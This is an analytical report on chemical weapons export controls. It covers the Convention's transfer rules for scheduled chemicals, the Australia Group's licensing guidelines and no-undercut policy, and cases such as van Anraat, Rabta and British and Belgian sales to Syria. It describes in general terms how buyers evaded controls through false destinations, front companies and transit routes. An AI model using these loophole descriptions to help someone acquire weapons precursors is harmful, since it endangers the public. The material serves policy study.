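*Verification Annex Part VII* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) forbids transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals to or from states outside the Convention. The ban took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force. A chemical company in a non-member state therefore loses both suppliers and customers in member states, which gives its government a commercial reason to join. The Conference of the States Parties has exempted consumer goods and products that contain only a little of a Schedule 2 chemical.

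A party may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party, but it must first obtain an end-use certificate from the recipient state. The certificate must state:

- that the buyer will use the chemicals only for purposes the Convention permits
- that nobody will transfer them again
- their types and quantities
- their end use or uses
- the names and addresses of the end users.

A licensing officer can use these details to check whether the named factory exists and could use that much of the chemical. But the promise comes from a government that has not accepted the Convention's inspections, so the OPCW has no routine means of checking it. Under the treaty, the certificate is only one of the "necessary measures" that the exporting state must take, so a government cannot approve the sale on the certificate alone. Similarly, under the US Department of Commerce's export rules, a certificate doesn't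 relieve an exporter of any requirement to get a licence.

The negotiators left open whether certificates would be enough and instructed the Conference to consider other measures in 2002, five years after the Convention entered into force. The parties have not extended the Schedule 2 ban to Schedule 3 chemicals.

### One order, two destinations

Suppose a German firm receives an order for 40 tonnes of a chemical from a buyer in either Jordan, which is a party to the Convention, or Egypt, which is not. The example covers only the Convention's rules, though German law may add others.

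If the chemical is on Schedule 1, the sale is illegal in both cases, because no party may hold or acquire that much. A realistic order would be a few grams of nerve agent for testing alarms. Germany could allow that shipment to Jordan after both governments had given 30 days' notice, and both would include it in their annual declarations. It could not allow the same shipment to Egypt, even for protective use.

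If the chemical is thiodiglycol, which is on Schedule 2, the sale to Egypt is illegal, while the sale to Jordan needs no advance notice or certificate. Under the treaty, a Jordanian ink maker that mixes thiodiglycol into its product is "processing" it. If the firm uses all 40 tonnes in a year, Jordan must declare the site and the OPCW may inspect it. A trading company that only stores and resells the drums is the kind of buyer most likely to conceal the real customer. But it doesn't produce, process or consume the thiodiglycol, so Jordan doesn't have to declare its warehouse, and the chemical would appear only in the national totals for imports and exports.

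If the chemical is triethanolamine, which is on Schedule 3, the firm can ship it to Egypt once the Egyptian government has supplied the certificate, and to Jordan without one. A shampoo maker in Jordan would never have to declare its plant, however much it bought, because the declaration rules for Schedule 3 cover only plants that produce the chemicals. Germany and Jordan would each include the trade in their national totals, which are due 90 days after the end of the year. If the shipment left in early January, the OPCW might not learn of it for almost 15 months. It could then compare the two countries' figures and ask about a discrepancy, but by then the buyer could have used or resold the chemical.

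### What the Schedules leave uncontrolled

The Schedules list only chemicals, so their trade rules don't apply to reactor vessels, pumps or other equipment. The Schedules also omit many precursors and toxic chemicals. The general purpose criterion covers those chemicals if someone wants them for a weapon, but the treaty requires no notice, certificate or trade report for them. This is partly why the Australia Group's list is longer.

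National law can fill these gaps, but often it doesn't even cover the scheduled chemicals. In 2022 the OPCW found that only 109 parties, or 56 per cent, had complete rules for reporting Schedule 3 production. Some of the others have little chemical industry to report, so the figure overstates the practical problem. But such countries can still be useful places to route a shipment.

The largest gap is trade in Schedule 3 chemicals between parties. The exporting government must not knowingly assist a weapons programme and has a general duty under Article VI, but the Schedules do not require it to ask who the end user is, obtain a promise against resale, or make any other check before the goods leave. The certificate rule applies only to sales to states outside the treaty, four of which are UN members. The gap is only somewhat smaller for Schedule 2 chemicals, because factories that use them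 may face inspection.

The Convention is this lenient because Article VI gives parties a right to trade in toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and Article XI protects free trade among them. Requiring a certificate for every drum of a shampoo ingredient would also burden much harmless business. Member states have promised not to make chemical weapons and have accepted inspections, so they are usually safer customers than non-members.

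But a country's membership is weak evidence of how a particular buyer there will use a chemical. Syria joined the Convention in October 2013. The OPCW has since found that the former Syrian authorities continually tried to mislead it about the extent of their chemical weapons programme, and that Syrian forces carried out some of the chemical attacks that followed. Throughout that period, the transfer rules for Schedule 3 treated Syria like any other party. A government that wanted to know how a Syrian importer would use a Schedule 3 chemical had to ask under its own export laws.

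## How does the Australia Group control exports, and what does its no-undercut policy require?

The Convention lets a firm ship a Schedule 3 chemical to any member state without finding out who will use it, and its trade rules don't cover equipment. Governments in the Australia Group address much of this through their own export laws. They require licences for the same items, judge applications by the same factors, and are expected to tell one another when they refuse a licence. Under the group's no-undercut policy, a government that wants to approve a sale another has refused must first consult the government that refused it, but that government can't veto the sale.

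The common pattern comes from the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). It is a template that begins "The Government of xxx", so any government can adopt it by filling in its name.

### Which exports need a licence

Suppose the government of the firm that wants to sell 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a trading company abroad belongs to the group. Thiodiglycol is the first entry on the group's list of precursors, so the firm has to apply for a licence. It needs one for any foreign destination, whether or not the buyer's country has joined the Convention, although EU members follow EU rules for trade among themselves.

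The Australia Group has five of these common control lists, covering chemical weapons precursors, chemical plants and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The chemical equipment list fills a gap in the Convention. In 2002 it included reactors, heat exchangers and multi-walled piping, according to *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a US General Accounting Office audit of four export-control groups.

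Published counts of the precursors differ because the list has kept growing. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the group began in June 1985 with a core list of five chemicals. Members soon added a longer warning list, which they shared with their chemical industries so that firms could report suspicious orders. They agreed to control 50 precursors in May 1991 and 54 a year later. GAO still counted 54 in October 2002, of which 20 were not scheduled chemicals. *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group*, a slide deck from February 2020, gives 64, of which about 25 were unscheduled.

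The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), dated 1 October 2025, has 91 entries, of which 40 carry a Schedule number and 51 do not. The group's *Activities* page gives an outdated figure of 89. The group updated its lists again in June 2026, so the total may have changed.

Some of the unscheduled precursors have everyday uses. Sodium fluoride is an ingredient in many toothpastes, but it can also supply the fluorine in sarin. In February 2020, the group added 24 precursors of the Novichok agents, which make up nearly half of the 51. The parties to the Convention had already agreed to put the agents themselves on Schedule 1. Costanzi Research's *Australia Group Update* explains that the list already covered the phosphorus precursors for some of these agents, because makers of older nerve agents use the same ones.

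### How the group changes its lists

According to Brockmann, licensing and policy officials agree most changes to the lists by consensus at a separate Implementation Meeting, usually without further approval from the annual plenary. Between meetings, the group can use a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if no member objects by a deadline.

The Australia Group added the Novichok precursors this way. Officials met in Bratislava on 6 February 2020, and the Australia Group (2020) announced the additions on 28 February. That was quick for a body of more than 40 members, but the announcement came almost two years after the Salisbury poisoning.

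A decision by the group takes legal effect in a member country only when that country's government changes its own rules. The United States did so for the 24 precursors in June 2020, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020). In its audit of the four export-control groups, GAO found that some members took as much as a year to adopt agreed changes. In the meantime, a buyer can order from a member that has not yet adopted them.

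### How a government judges an application

Under paragraph 2 of the Australia Group's Guidelines, a government refuses a licence if it judges that the buyer intends the goods for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is "a significant risk of diversion". The diversion ground matters more in practice, because a licensing officer can often see a risk without being able to show intent.

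It also makes the Guidelines stricter than the most plausible reading of the never-assist clause, although they are only a political commitment. The government that noticed an oversized order and an evasive trader probably did not breach the clause, but the same facts look very much like a significant risk of diversion, so under the Guidelines it should refuse. The government that approved every application unread would be ignoring the Guidelines, which call for vigilance over every transfer of a listed item.

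Paragraph 4 sets out what the officer should consider:

- any record the parties have of weapons proliferation, terrorism or clandestine buying
- the recipient state's chemical and biological capabilities and aims
- whether the stated use is appropriate, and how much the item could add to a weapons programme
- the role of brokers and other intermediaries, including whether they can produce an authenticated certificate naming the importer and the final user
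- whether a government has refused this end user before, whether the end user has diverted earlier goods, and whether it can store the item securely
- how well the recipient state, and any state along the route, controls its own exports
- which treaties apply
- the risk that terrorists will get hold of the item

(Paragraph 2 sends the reader to paragraph 3 for these factors. The slip was already there in June 2002, when the group first published the Guidelines.)

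The list has grown since 2002. The text in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002) has only five factors and lacks the ones about intermediaries, other countries' export controls and terrorists. The factor on intermediaries is the one that counts against the thiodiglycol order, because a trader who won't name its customer cannot produce a certificate naming that customer. The factors are not weighted and the list is open-ended, so two conscientious governments could reach different answers about the same buyer.

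Before approving a listed item, the exporting government should also satisfy itself that the buyer doesn't intend to re-export it, or that the buyer's government would control any re-export under the same Guidelines. If it can't establish either, it should get an assurance that nobody will send the item to a third country without its consent. The 2002 and 2015 versions of the Guidelines are the same on this point.

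The final decision remains the government's "sole and sovereign judgment". The Guidelines do not provide for other members to review an approval. A government may also use faster procedures for destinations whose non-proliferation record it considers consistently excellent. Most countries deny very few applications, according to *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group*.

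### Whole plants, components and unlisted goods

A buyer who cannot get a precursor might try to buy the means of making it. Under the Australia Group's Guidelines, governments should therefore not let an exporter defeat the purpose of the controls by selling a whole plant, "on any scale", designed to produce a chemical or biological agent or a listed precursor. A complete thiodiglycol plant falls under this clause, even if none of its pumps or pipes is on the equipment list.

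A similar clause covers a listed component inside an unlisted machine. The government considers whether the component is the machine's principal element, based on its quantity, its value and the know-how involved, and whether the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. A specialised valve in a large refinery would probably be exempt from the control, but not a valve in a machine that was little more than packaging for it.

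Catch-all controls cover items that are on no control list. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons, the exporter needs a licence for it. If the exporter is *aware* that an item is intended for such weapons, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

The government can therefore act on a possibility, while the exporter has to report only what it knows. A chlorine dealer who only suspects a customer has no duty under the Guidelines to tell anyone. National laws vary and can go further. GAO reported in 2002 that some countries had to show that the exporter had absolute knowledge of the weapons use, whereas the United States had to show only that the exporter knew or suspected it. A 2001 US Commerce Department report found that such differences complicated cooperation between law-enforcement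 agencies.

The group was the first export-control regime to put a catch-all clause in its public guidelines, according to its own June 2002 press release, which the Acronym Institute reproduces. At that time the clause applied only to members. By 2015 it had moved into the main text, which non-members can also adopt.

### The no-undercut policy, clause by clause

One government's export licensing achieves little if the buyer can place the same order in another country. According to a chronology by FAS, the group began to address this in May 1989, when it adopted a US proposal that members notify one another of licence denials. FAS dates the no-undercut policy to June 1993. The Australia Group (1993) press release from that month supports the date, but it describes the agreement as "a clearer understanding of procedures", which suggests that members already had a looser practice. The group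 first published the policy's wording in its June 2002 Guidelines, and the 2015 version repeats it unchanged.

When one member has denied an export, the policy's published text says another member's licence for an essentially identical export "will only be granted after consultations with that participant". A member that has consulted and still disagrees may approve the sale. The 1993 press release makes the policy sound stronger, because its stated aim was that a denial by one member "would be respected by all other members".

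**"Essentially identical"** means the same chemical or, for equipment, the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. Read literally, the same-consignee condition applies only to equipment, so if one member refused to sell thiodiglycol to a suspicious trader, every member would have to consult before selling thiodiglycol to anyone. That can't be the intention, and it makes more sense to apply the condition to chemicals too. Quantity doesn't matter, so if one member refuses 20 tonnes, another must consult before it licenses two tonnes for the same trader.

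The word "same" may be too narrow for chemicals. Triethanolamine and triethanolamine hydrochloride have separate entries on the Australia Group's precursor list, so a strict reader could treat them as different chemicals. If one member refused to sell a buyer triethanolamine, the buyer could then order the hydrochloride from another member without triggering a consultation.

The no-undercut duty binds only members, and it arises only when an export has been "denied by another AG participant." It appears under further provisions for participants, so Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro, which have declared that they will follow the Guidelines without joining, have not taken it on. If a member has already licensed a sale when another member denies it, the text doesn't require the first member to reopen its decision.

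Under the "after consultations" requirement, a member considering a sale need only talk to the member that refused it. The rest of the group has no formal role. The Australia Group's text refers to "agreed procedures" but doesn't set them out, and it includes no deadline for a reply or standard for what counts as a proper consultation.

The no-undercut duty applies to a denial "provided it has not expired or been rescinded," so it ends when the denial lapses or the government withdraws it. The Guidelines don't specify how long a denial lasts. An expiry rule is reasonable because a company can change hands or a country can give up its weapons programme, but a buyer can also wait for the denial to lapse.

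The no-undercut policy doesn't cover catch-all denials. If one member uses its catch-all powers to stop a shipment of chlorine, another member may license the same shipment, or never require a licence for it, without telling the first. The Guidelines encourage members to exchange information on catch-all denials but don't require them to act on it. This is a considerable gap, because catch-all controls apply to the goods that the lists leave out. It would be hard to close completely, since a catch-all denial often depends on one government's intelligence about one buyer, and another government may not require a licence for that item unless it shares the suspicion.

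### Why exporters need such a rule: a game with two suppliers

A small game shows the problem the policy has to overcome. Suppose states X and Y are the only suppliers of a precursor, and a buyer with a suspected weapons programme wants some. Each government either denies its firms a licence or lets them offer to sell. The order is worth 10 to a state that fills it alone, or 5 each if both offer and share it. Any sale also harms each state by 8, because it brings the buyer closer to a weapon that threatens both. In the table, X's result comes first.

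| | Y denies | Y offers |
|---|---|---|
| **X denies** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **X offers** | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If Y denies, X gets 0 by denying and 10 − 8 = 2 by offering. If Y offers, the buyer gets the chemical whatever X does, so X gets −8 by denying and 5 − 8 = −3 by offering. Whatever Y does, X does better by offering. Y faces the same choice, so both offer and get −3 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had denied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

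The dilemma depends on how the profit from a sale compares with the harm. If the harm were 12 instead of 8, X would lose 2 by selling alone, so it would refuse as long as it expected Y to refuse too. Suppliers are most tempted to undercut when the sale is lucrative and the danger looks modest or remote.

Now suppose a state suffers political damage, *c*, when it licenses a sale the other has denied. It has to explain itself to an ally, and the ally may trust it less with intelligence. If Y denies, X now gets 2 − *c* by offering. When *c* is above 2, this is less than the 0 X gets by denying, so X denies too. If *c* is 3, for instance, offering gives X −1. Neither state then gains by offering when the other denies.

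The political cost alone doesn't guarantee that both governments deny. If Y offers, there is no denial for X to undercut, and X still prefers −3 from offering to −8 from denying. So if the two governments decide at the same time, each guessing what the other will do, both can still end up offering. Sharing denials solves this. If X decides first and reports its denial, Y compares 2 − *c* with 0 and denies as well. X can foresee this, so it denies and gets 0 instead of the −3 it would get from offering.

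This only works if Y hears of the denial before it licenses the sale, and if X would find out about an undercut. Suppose a state that undercuts a denial is caught one time in four. Its expected loss is then *c*/4, so *c* has to exceed 8 to deter undercutting.

An outside seller does more damage. Suppose Z, which doesn't belong to the group, is willing to fill the whole order. If X and Y both deny, Z sells, and X and Y each suffer the harm of 8 and gain nothing from the sale. If X shares the order with Z instead, it gets 5 − 8 − *c*, or −3 − *c*, which is better than −8 whenever *c* is below 5. A political cost of 3 was enough to keep X and Y from selling when they were the only suppliers, but now it isn't. A higher cost would keep them out of the sale, but the policy would still fail because the buyer would get its chemical from Z. X and Y would be at −8 each, compared with about −4.7 each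 if all three had shared the order.

Z might sell without being reckless, because it may judge the buyer differently or have no procedure for learning of the group's denials. China, which GAO called a major supplier in 2002, is still outside the group. The game is also harsher than real trade, because it lets Z supply the same goods just as fast and as well. If Z's product is worse or slower to arrive, X and Y still hinder the buyer by refusing to sell. How much such refusals have hindered buyers in practice is a historical question.

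### Where buyers and members can slip past it

The easiest way for a trader whom one member has refused to get around the policy is to set up another company. An application from that company has a different consignee, so it triggers no duty to consult. The Guidelines partly address this by listing earlier denials to the *end user* as a risk factor, so an officer who knows who is behind the new company should count the old refusal against it. Members also share information about buying methods. Brockmann describes an Information Exchange, held as part of the group's meetings, in which they discuss particular countries and trends in illicit procurement. But the officer still has to work out who is behind the new company.

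Members cannot easily tell whether others keep to the policy. In 2002 they reported denials but not approvals, and GAO concluded that this made undercutting hard to detect. A State Department official replied that members police themselves and that the policy depends on trust. That may be fair for close allies, but in terms of the game it means a low chance of discovery, so the political penalty must be high to deter undercutting. According to FAS, the United States had proposed sharing approvals of chemical exports in June 1990. Companies have a reason to resist, since a list of approved exports would reveal their customers to competitors.

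The Australia Group's *Membership* criteria require applicants to agree to keep what members exchange confidential and to run a denial notification system that protects commercial secrets. The group publishes its lists, its Guidelines and a statement after each plenary, but no record of denials or consultations. Outside researchers therefore cannot calculate how often one member has asked another about a denial, or how often the sale went ahead afterwards.

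The policy also depends on governments issuing and reporting denials, which they may not do. GAO found that the United States had not reported 27 denials to the group from 1996 onward. The denials covered listed items bound for countries that included China, India and Syria, and 15 involved chemicals that could serve as precursors. The State Department argued that it didn't have to report them because it had refused the licences for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons. The group's secretariat disagreed and told the auditors that members should report every denial of a listed item. The department's own records also showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the denials for those weapons concerns, which weakened its argument.

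Other governments may have reported even less. In each of the four groups that GAO examined, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a denial. Some may receive few applications for sensitive goods. Several countries, including Australia, France and Japan, also discouraged exporters from applying when a refusal was likely. This stops the sale but leaves no denial to report, so the buyer can approach another country with no refusal on record.

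The low rate of denials does not by itself show whether controls are lax. Most trade in these goods is legitimate, and the Australia Group maintains that its measures affect only sales to a small number of countries where there is evidence of interest in such weapons or a risk of diversion to terrorists. If that is true, denials would be rare, but they would also be rare if officials approved applications with little scrutiny. The unreported denials are more worrying, because the other members never learned that a government had refused a sale.

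The group was also slow to share denials in 2002. It circulated notices on paper once a week, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, its counterpart for nuclear goods, took two days on average by email. The chair of one of the four groups told GAO that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to shop around. When the auditors asked the State Department for its Australia Group denial records, officials needed six months to find them in drawers of paper files. The group may well have improved its system since then. In July 2025 the Australia Group (2025) reported progress on revising key policies but did not name them.

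Any tightening of the no-undercut policy would need consensus, so a single member could block a reporting deadline or a rule on approvals. US officials told GAO that consensus was useful because it also let the United States stop proposals it disliked. Vetoes are less of a problem in the Australia Group than in the other three export control groups. Experts accused Russia of obstructing decisions in those three, but it has never been a member of the Australia Group. Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of the four in agreeing changes to its control lists, though he also notes that it has made no major reform in the past ten years.

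## Have supplier controls kept chemicals out of weapons programmes?

Iraq, Libya and Syria bought much of what they needed for chemical weapons from foreign firms. Some of those sales were legal because the seller's country didn't control the goods, so they aren't evidence of whether controls work. In other cases exporters evaded a licence requirement, usually by lying about the destination. Governments have also stopped sales, but they rarely announce it. On the available evidence, controls probably slow a weapons programme and narrow its choice of suppliers, but they have not stopped a government with money and a willing middleman.

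### Iraq

In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol to Iraq through a Dutch firm. Belgium had no export controls on chemicals, so the sale broke no law and needed no licence. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders 1990), a Belgian study of how such programmes found suppliers, reports that the company knew the chemical was going to Baghdad and believed it was for agriculture. One of the company's vice-presidents later told a parliamentary inquiry that farm-chemical makers often ordered 500 to 3,000 tonnes of sulphur compounds. A pesticide researcher at the US Department of Agriculture doubted that farm-chemical makers used thiodiglycol at all, and thought sales for other purposes came to a few tens of tonnes at most. A licensing officer could have questioned the agricultural explanation.

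According to Zanders, the German firm Karl Kolb obtained every export licence West Germany required before it shipped Iraq a complete pesticide plant. The CIA concluded in March 1984 that the firm had probably helped Iraq's nerve-gas programme without knowing it.

Governments began to add controls in the spring of 1984. The United States barred exports of five chemicals to Iran and Iraq from 30 March, after intercepting a shipment of potassium fluoride, and Belgium required a licence for thiodiglycol from 20 June. The new rules led to very few convictions. In 1985 Dutch officials raided Melchemie, a small trading firm in Arnhem, and found proof that it had shipped controlled chemicals to Iraq. The firm was fined 100,000 guilders. As of March 1990, Zanders knew of no other successful prosecution in an Australia Group country. West Germany was investigating twelve firms by the end of 1986 but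 had to drop the charges because the firms had broken no law.

The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat became Iraq's main source of thiodiglycol after these controls began. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) quotes the Hague appeal court's finding that he bought the chemical in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. His first shipment arrived towards the summer of 1985, and by the spring of 1988 he had supplied at least 1,116 tonnes. The appeal court also found that all other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, so Iraq depended on him completely from 1985.

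Both countries where he bought the chemical belonged to the Australia Group, but some members restricted exports only to particular countries, such as Iran and Iraq. The United States did not extend its rules to most of the world until August 1987. A trader with companies in unrestricted countries could have avoided the controls by naming one of those companies as the buyer.

A Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in December 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove he had genocidal intent. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. According to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, the appeal court concluded he knew that Iraq could and would use the resulting weapons against its enemies. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but cut six months from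 the sentence, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The European Court rejected his application a year later.

The case shows that a supplier can go to prison for what a customer does with a chemical. But accessory liability requires an underlying crime, which here was Iraq's use of mustard gas, so this charge would have failed if Iraq had only stockpiled the gas. The first judgment also came more than 17 years after the last shipment, too late to affect Iraq's supply.

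### The Rabta plant in Libya

West Germany had tightened its rules before German firms helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. From August 1984 it required a licence to export plants or equipment suited to making mustard gas and other highly toxic compounds, except to other industrialised countries in the OECD. From November 1984 the licensing office had to refer every such application for Libya to the federal government.

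The German firm Imhausen-Chemie got round these rules by pretending that the plant was for Hong Kong. Zanders, who pieced the story together from press reports, describes two projects called Pharma 150, one a real factory on a Hong Kong industrial estate and the other the plant at Rabta. Suppliers could therefore send equipment for "Pharma 150" without mentioning Libya, and several said they had believed the Hong Kong story. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* adds that the goods travelled through Hong Kong and Singapore on their way to Libya.

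The German licensing office was poorly equipped to notice. It had about 80 staff for some 80,000 applications a year, or roughly four per person each working day, and few of the staff had technical training. Belgium required a licence to export listed chemicals but not to move them through the country, and "Destination sea" was a valid entry on the transit papers. Press reports linked an Antwerp trading company, Cross Link, to a shipment of chemicals and building materials that went to Tripoli in February 1986 on a ship supposedly bound for Hong Kong. Belgian police arrested the company's owner in January 1989, but the law allowed charges only for fraud and forgery, not for the shipment itself.

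West Germany's intelligence was confused, and better intelligence might have helped. Its intelligence service reported in April 1980 that Libya wanted a chemical weapons plant, then believed for more than five years that the plant was somewhere other than Rabta. It first named Rabta in June 1987. The United States grew frustrated with West Germany's inaction and made the affair public around the start of 1989.

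Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, admitted that he realised the plant was for nerve gas soon after he accepted the $150 million contract in 1984, according to Time's *West Germany The Wages of Death*. (Zanders dates Imhausen's contracts with Libya's middleman to 1986.) Hippenstiel-Imhausen was sentenced to five years in prison for export violations and tax evasion; gaps in West German law kept prosecutors from bringing more serious charges. Eugen Lang, another executive, told the court that he had known the plant's purpose since 1986, according to JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*. He gave up a bonus of 225,000 marks. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reports that an engineer who helped design the plant was sentenced to 14 months and that 12 more cases were pending.

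By March 1990 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Rabta might have made as much as 30 tonnes of mustard gas. The scandal did lead to better controls. In February 1989 the European Community adopted a regulation on chemical exports that France, Greece and Denmark had rejected almost five years earlier, and in December Belgium began to require transit licences. Brockmann also credits the affair with significantly strengthening export controls.

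Libya kept buying in the 1990s, even under an arms embargo. DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008) describes a man who admitted supplying equipment used in poison-gas production. A German court gave him a suspended sentence that year, eleven years after jailing two accomplices. Libya also bought from a company in India, which was not then a member of the Australia Group. An AFP report in the Mail & Guardian says the company, based in Bombay, supplied equipment for a Libyan plant that its engineers were building in 1994.

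### British sales to Syria

Britain's early sales to Syria were legal too. After Syria joined the Convention in 2013, it gave the OPCW a confidential list of the states where it had obtained supplies, and Britain searched its own files. In July 2014, Foreign Secretary William Hague told Parliament in his *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies* that British firms had exported several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite in 1983 and again in 1985, and several hundred tonnes of trimethyl phosphite in 1986. He thought Syria had probably used these precursors to make nerve agents.

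Britain began controlling the first chemical in July 1985 and the second in June 1986. Hague did not give the months of the sales, so some may have taken place after the controls began. The dates do show a weakness of control lists, because for almost a year Britain required licences for one nerve-agent precursor but not another.

In 2003 a British firm asked the government about exporting ventilation fans to Syria. The fans were not on any control list, but officials considered the sale under licensing procedures anyway and found insufficient grounds to refuse it. Syria appears to have diverted the fans to a chemical weapons facility. The control failed because officials, who could have refused the sale, lacked the right information.

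Britain also licensed exports to Syria of fluorides, which are nerve-agent precursors with many ordinary uses. According to The Irish Times' *UK approved several chemical exports to Syria*, Britain approved five licences for more than 4,000 kg of sodium fluoride between 2004 and 2010. On 17 and 18 January 2012, with Syria in civil war, it approved two more, for 1,000 kg each of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride. The stated use was finishing aluminium for showers and window frames.

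*A new and better way for British arms export licensing*, a critical blog post from Deception in High Places, quotes official letters and lists the officials who reviewed the 2012 applications, including defence intelligence staff, the Foreign Office's Australia Group desk officer and the British authority for the Convention. None of them raised a concern about the end use, so the applications never reached a minister.

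Britain revoked the licences on 30 July 2012, after new EU sanctions took effect on 17 June, and the exporter had shipped nothing. The sanctions and the exporter's delay stopped the sale, which officials had approved when they assessed it. The exporter could lawfully have shipped the chemicals for five months before the new sanctions, so the UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013) is too generous in citing the case as proof that "the system works".

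Parliament's arms export committees called the 2012 approvals "irresponsible" and the earlier five "highly questionable", according to the UK Parliament's *MPs call for tightening over arms exports for external repression* (2014). Business Secretary Vince Cable defended the approvals by saying that no information linked the buyer to a weapons programme. The committees thought this was the wrong test. Syria was known to hold chemical weapons, had not joined the Convention and was at war, and the buyer appeared to exist mainly on paper. The committees proposed a very strong presumption against such sales to any country that holds chemical weapons, remains outside the Convention and isn't destroying its stocks under OPCW supervision. They had the better argument, because a licensing officer would have no information about a secret programme. But their rule would have stopped applying to Syria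 once it joined the Convention and began to destroy its declared stocks.

### Belgian sales to Syria

Isopropanol is a common disinfectant and cleaning agent, but it can also be used to make sarin, so the EU put it on its Syria sanctions list in July 2013. It isn't on the Convention's Schedules or the Australia Group's list, and by October 2013 Syria was a party to the Convention. The EU rule was therefore the only specific restriction on selling it to Syria.

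Three Belgian companies shipped isopropanol and other chemicals to Syria without licences between May 2014 and December 2016, as WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) describes. AAE Chemie Trading sold the chemicals, and Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics handled the paperwork and transport. The quantity is uncertain. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) gives 96 tonnes of isopropanol, while Middle East Eye's *Belgian firms face prosecution selling Assad nerve gas precursor* cites 168 tonnes for Syria and Lebanon together. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the convictions, uses the larger figure without mentioning Lebanon.

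The firms said they had acted in good faith. VRT NWS's *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?* reports that Belgium's interior minister told parliament that false declarations that the goods needed no licence may have duped the customs service. Officials noticed only when the chemicals were already in Syria.

The Antwerp court convicted all three companies in February 2019. It fined them about €921,000 in total but suspended all except €200,000. One manager received a four-month suspended sentence and another 12 months in prison. Prosecutors only had to show that the isopropanol was exported without a licence, not that any of it ended up in a weapon. This made the case much easier to prove than van Anraat's. It was also quicker, with the convictions coming just over two years after the last shipment.

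Even a simple licensing case can fail if it is brought too late. In 2021 a Rotterdam court convicted a manager of exporting 128,000 litres of acetone to Syria in breach of EU sanctions, according to Duane Morris. The court acquitted the company because it had been wound up before the prosecution began.

Exporters may still be shipping such goods without applying for a licence. In August 2022 German customs officers searched a network of chemical companies on suspicion that one of them had sent Russia more than 30 unlicensed shipments of toxic substances and laboratory equipment over three and a half years. These were still allegations when Quinn (2022) reported them in *Germany Investigates Firms for Chemical Exports*.

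### The never-assist clause in these cases

No state appears to have invoked the never-assist clause against a supplier's government in any of these cases. None could have done so over Iraq or Rabta, because the Convention did not exist yet. The clause bound Britain and Belgium when their officials and firms dealt with Syria in the 2000s and 2010s, but the British committees based their arguments on licensing policy and the Belgian prosecutors used sanctions law.

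If assistance requires knowledge, it is hard to see what case an accuser could have made against Britain or Belgium. British officials had found no concern about the fluoride buyer, and the 2012 chemicals never left the country. Belgian customs had received false declarations. A charge of carelessness would have been more plausible, particularly over the fluoride licences, but it is disputed whether the clause covers carelessness. When the United States invoked the clause over Syria, it accused Russia of military cooperation and concealment, not of selling chemicals.

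The clause may still have helped indirectly, by giving governments a reason to pass export laws. But no government has yet had to defend a commercial sale under it, so its meaning for trade remains untested.

### Did controls raise the cost or cause delay?

The court findings on van Anraat allow a rough comparison of Iraq's thiodiglycol supply before and after 1984. He supplied at least 1,116 tonnes, which the appeal court put at 38 per cent or more of what Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. If both figures are exact, Iraq received about 2,940 tonnes, of which other suppliers provided about 1,820 tonnes by the end of 1984, or roughly 360 tonnes a year. Van Anraat delivered about 197 tonnes in 1985, then the remaining 920 or so by the spring of 1988, at roughly 400 tonnes a year.

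So Iraq's supply seems to have fallen by almost half for one year and then recovered. The estimate is crude, because both of the court's figures are minimums and Iraq's earlier purchases were uneven, with 500 tonnes in the 1983 Belgian sale alone. But it fits the court's view that van Anraat let Iraq continue its attacks almost "in full force".

It is unclear whether export controls caused even the one-year fall. Phillips Petroleum stopped selling in 1984 as soon as it knew Iraq was using mustard gas, before Belgium required a licence. The appeal court attributed other suppliers' withdrawal to growing international pressure. Some firms probably left because of new laws, and others because they did not want to be involved in gas attacks or a scandal.

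Sellers who broke or evaded controls don't seem to have earned enormous profits either. Imhausen made $12 million, or 8 per cent, on its $150 million contract. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits*, a court in The Hague ordered van Anraat to repay €540,000 in illegal profits. That is less than €500 for each tonne he supplied. These suppliers would presumably have wanted more if they had expected to be caught. The figures leave out any padding in the contract price and any profit the court could not establish, so they are only weak evidence that the controls were cheap to evade.

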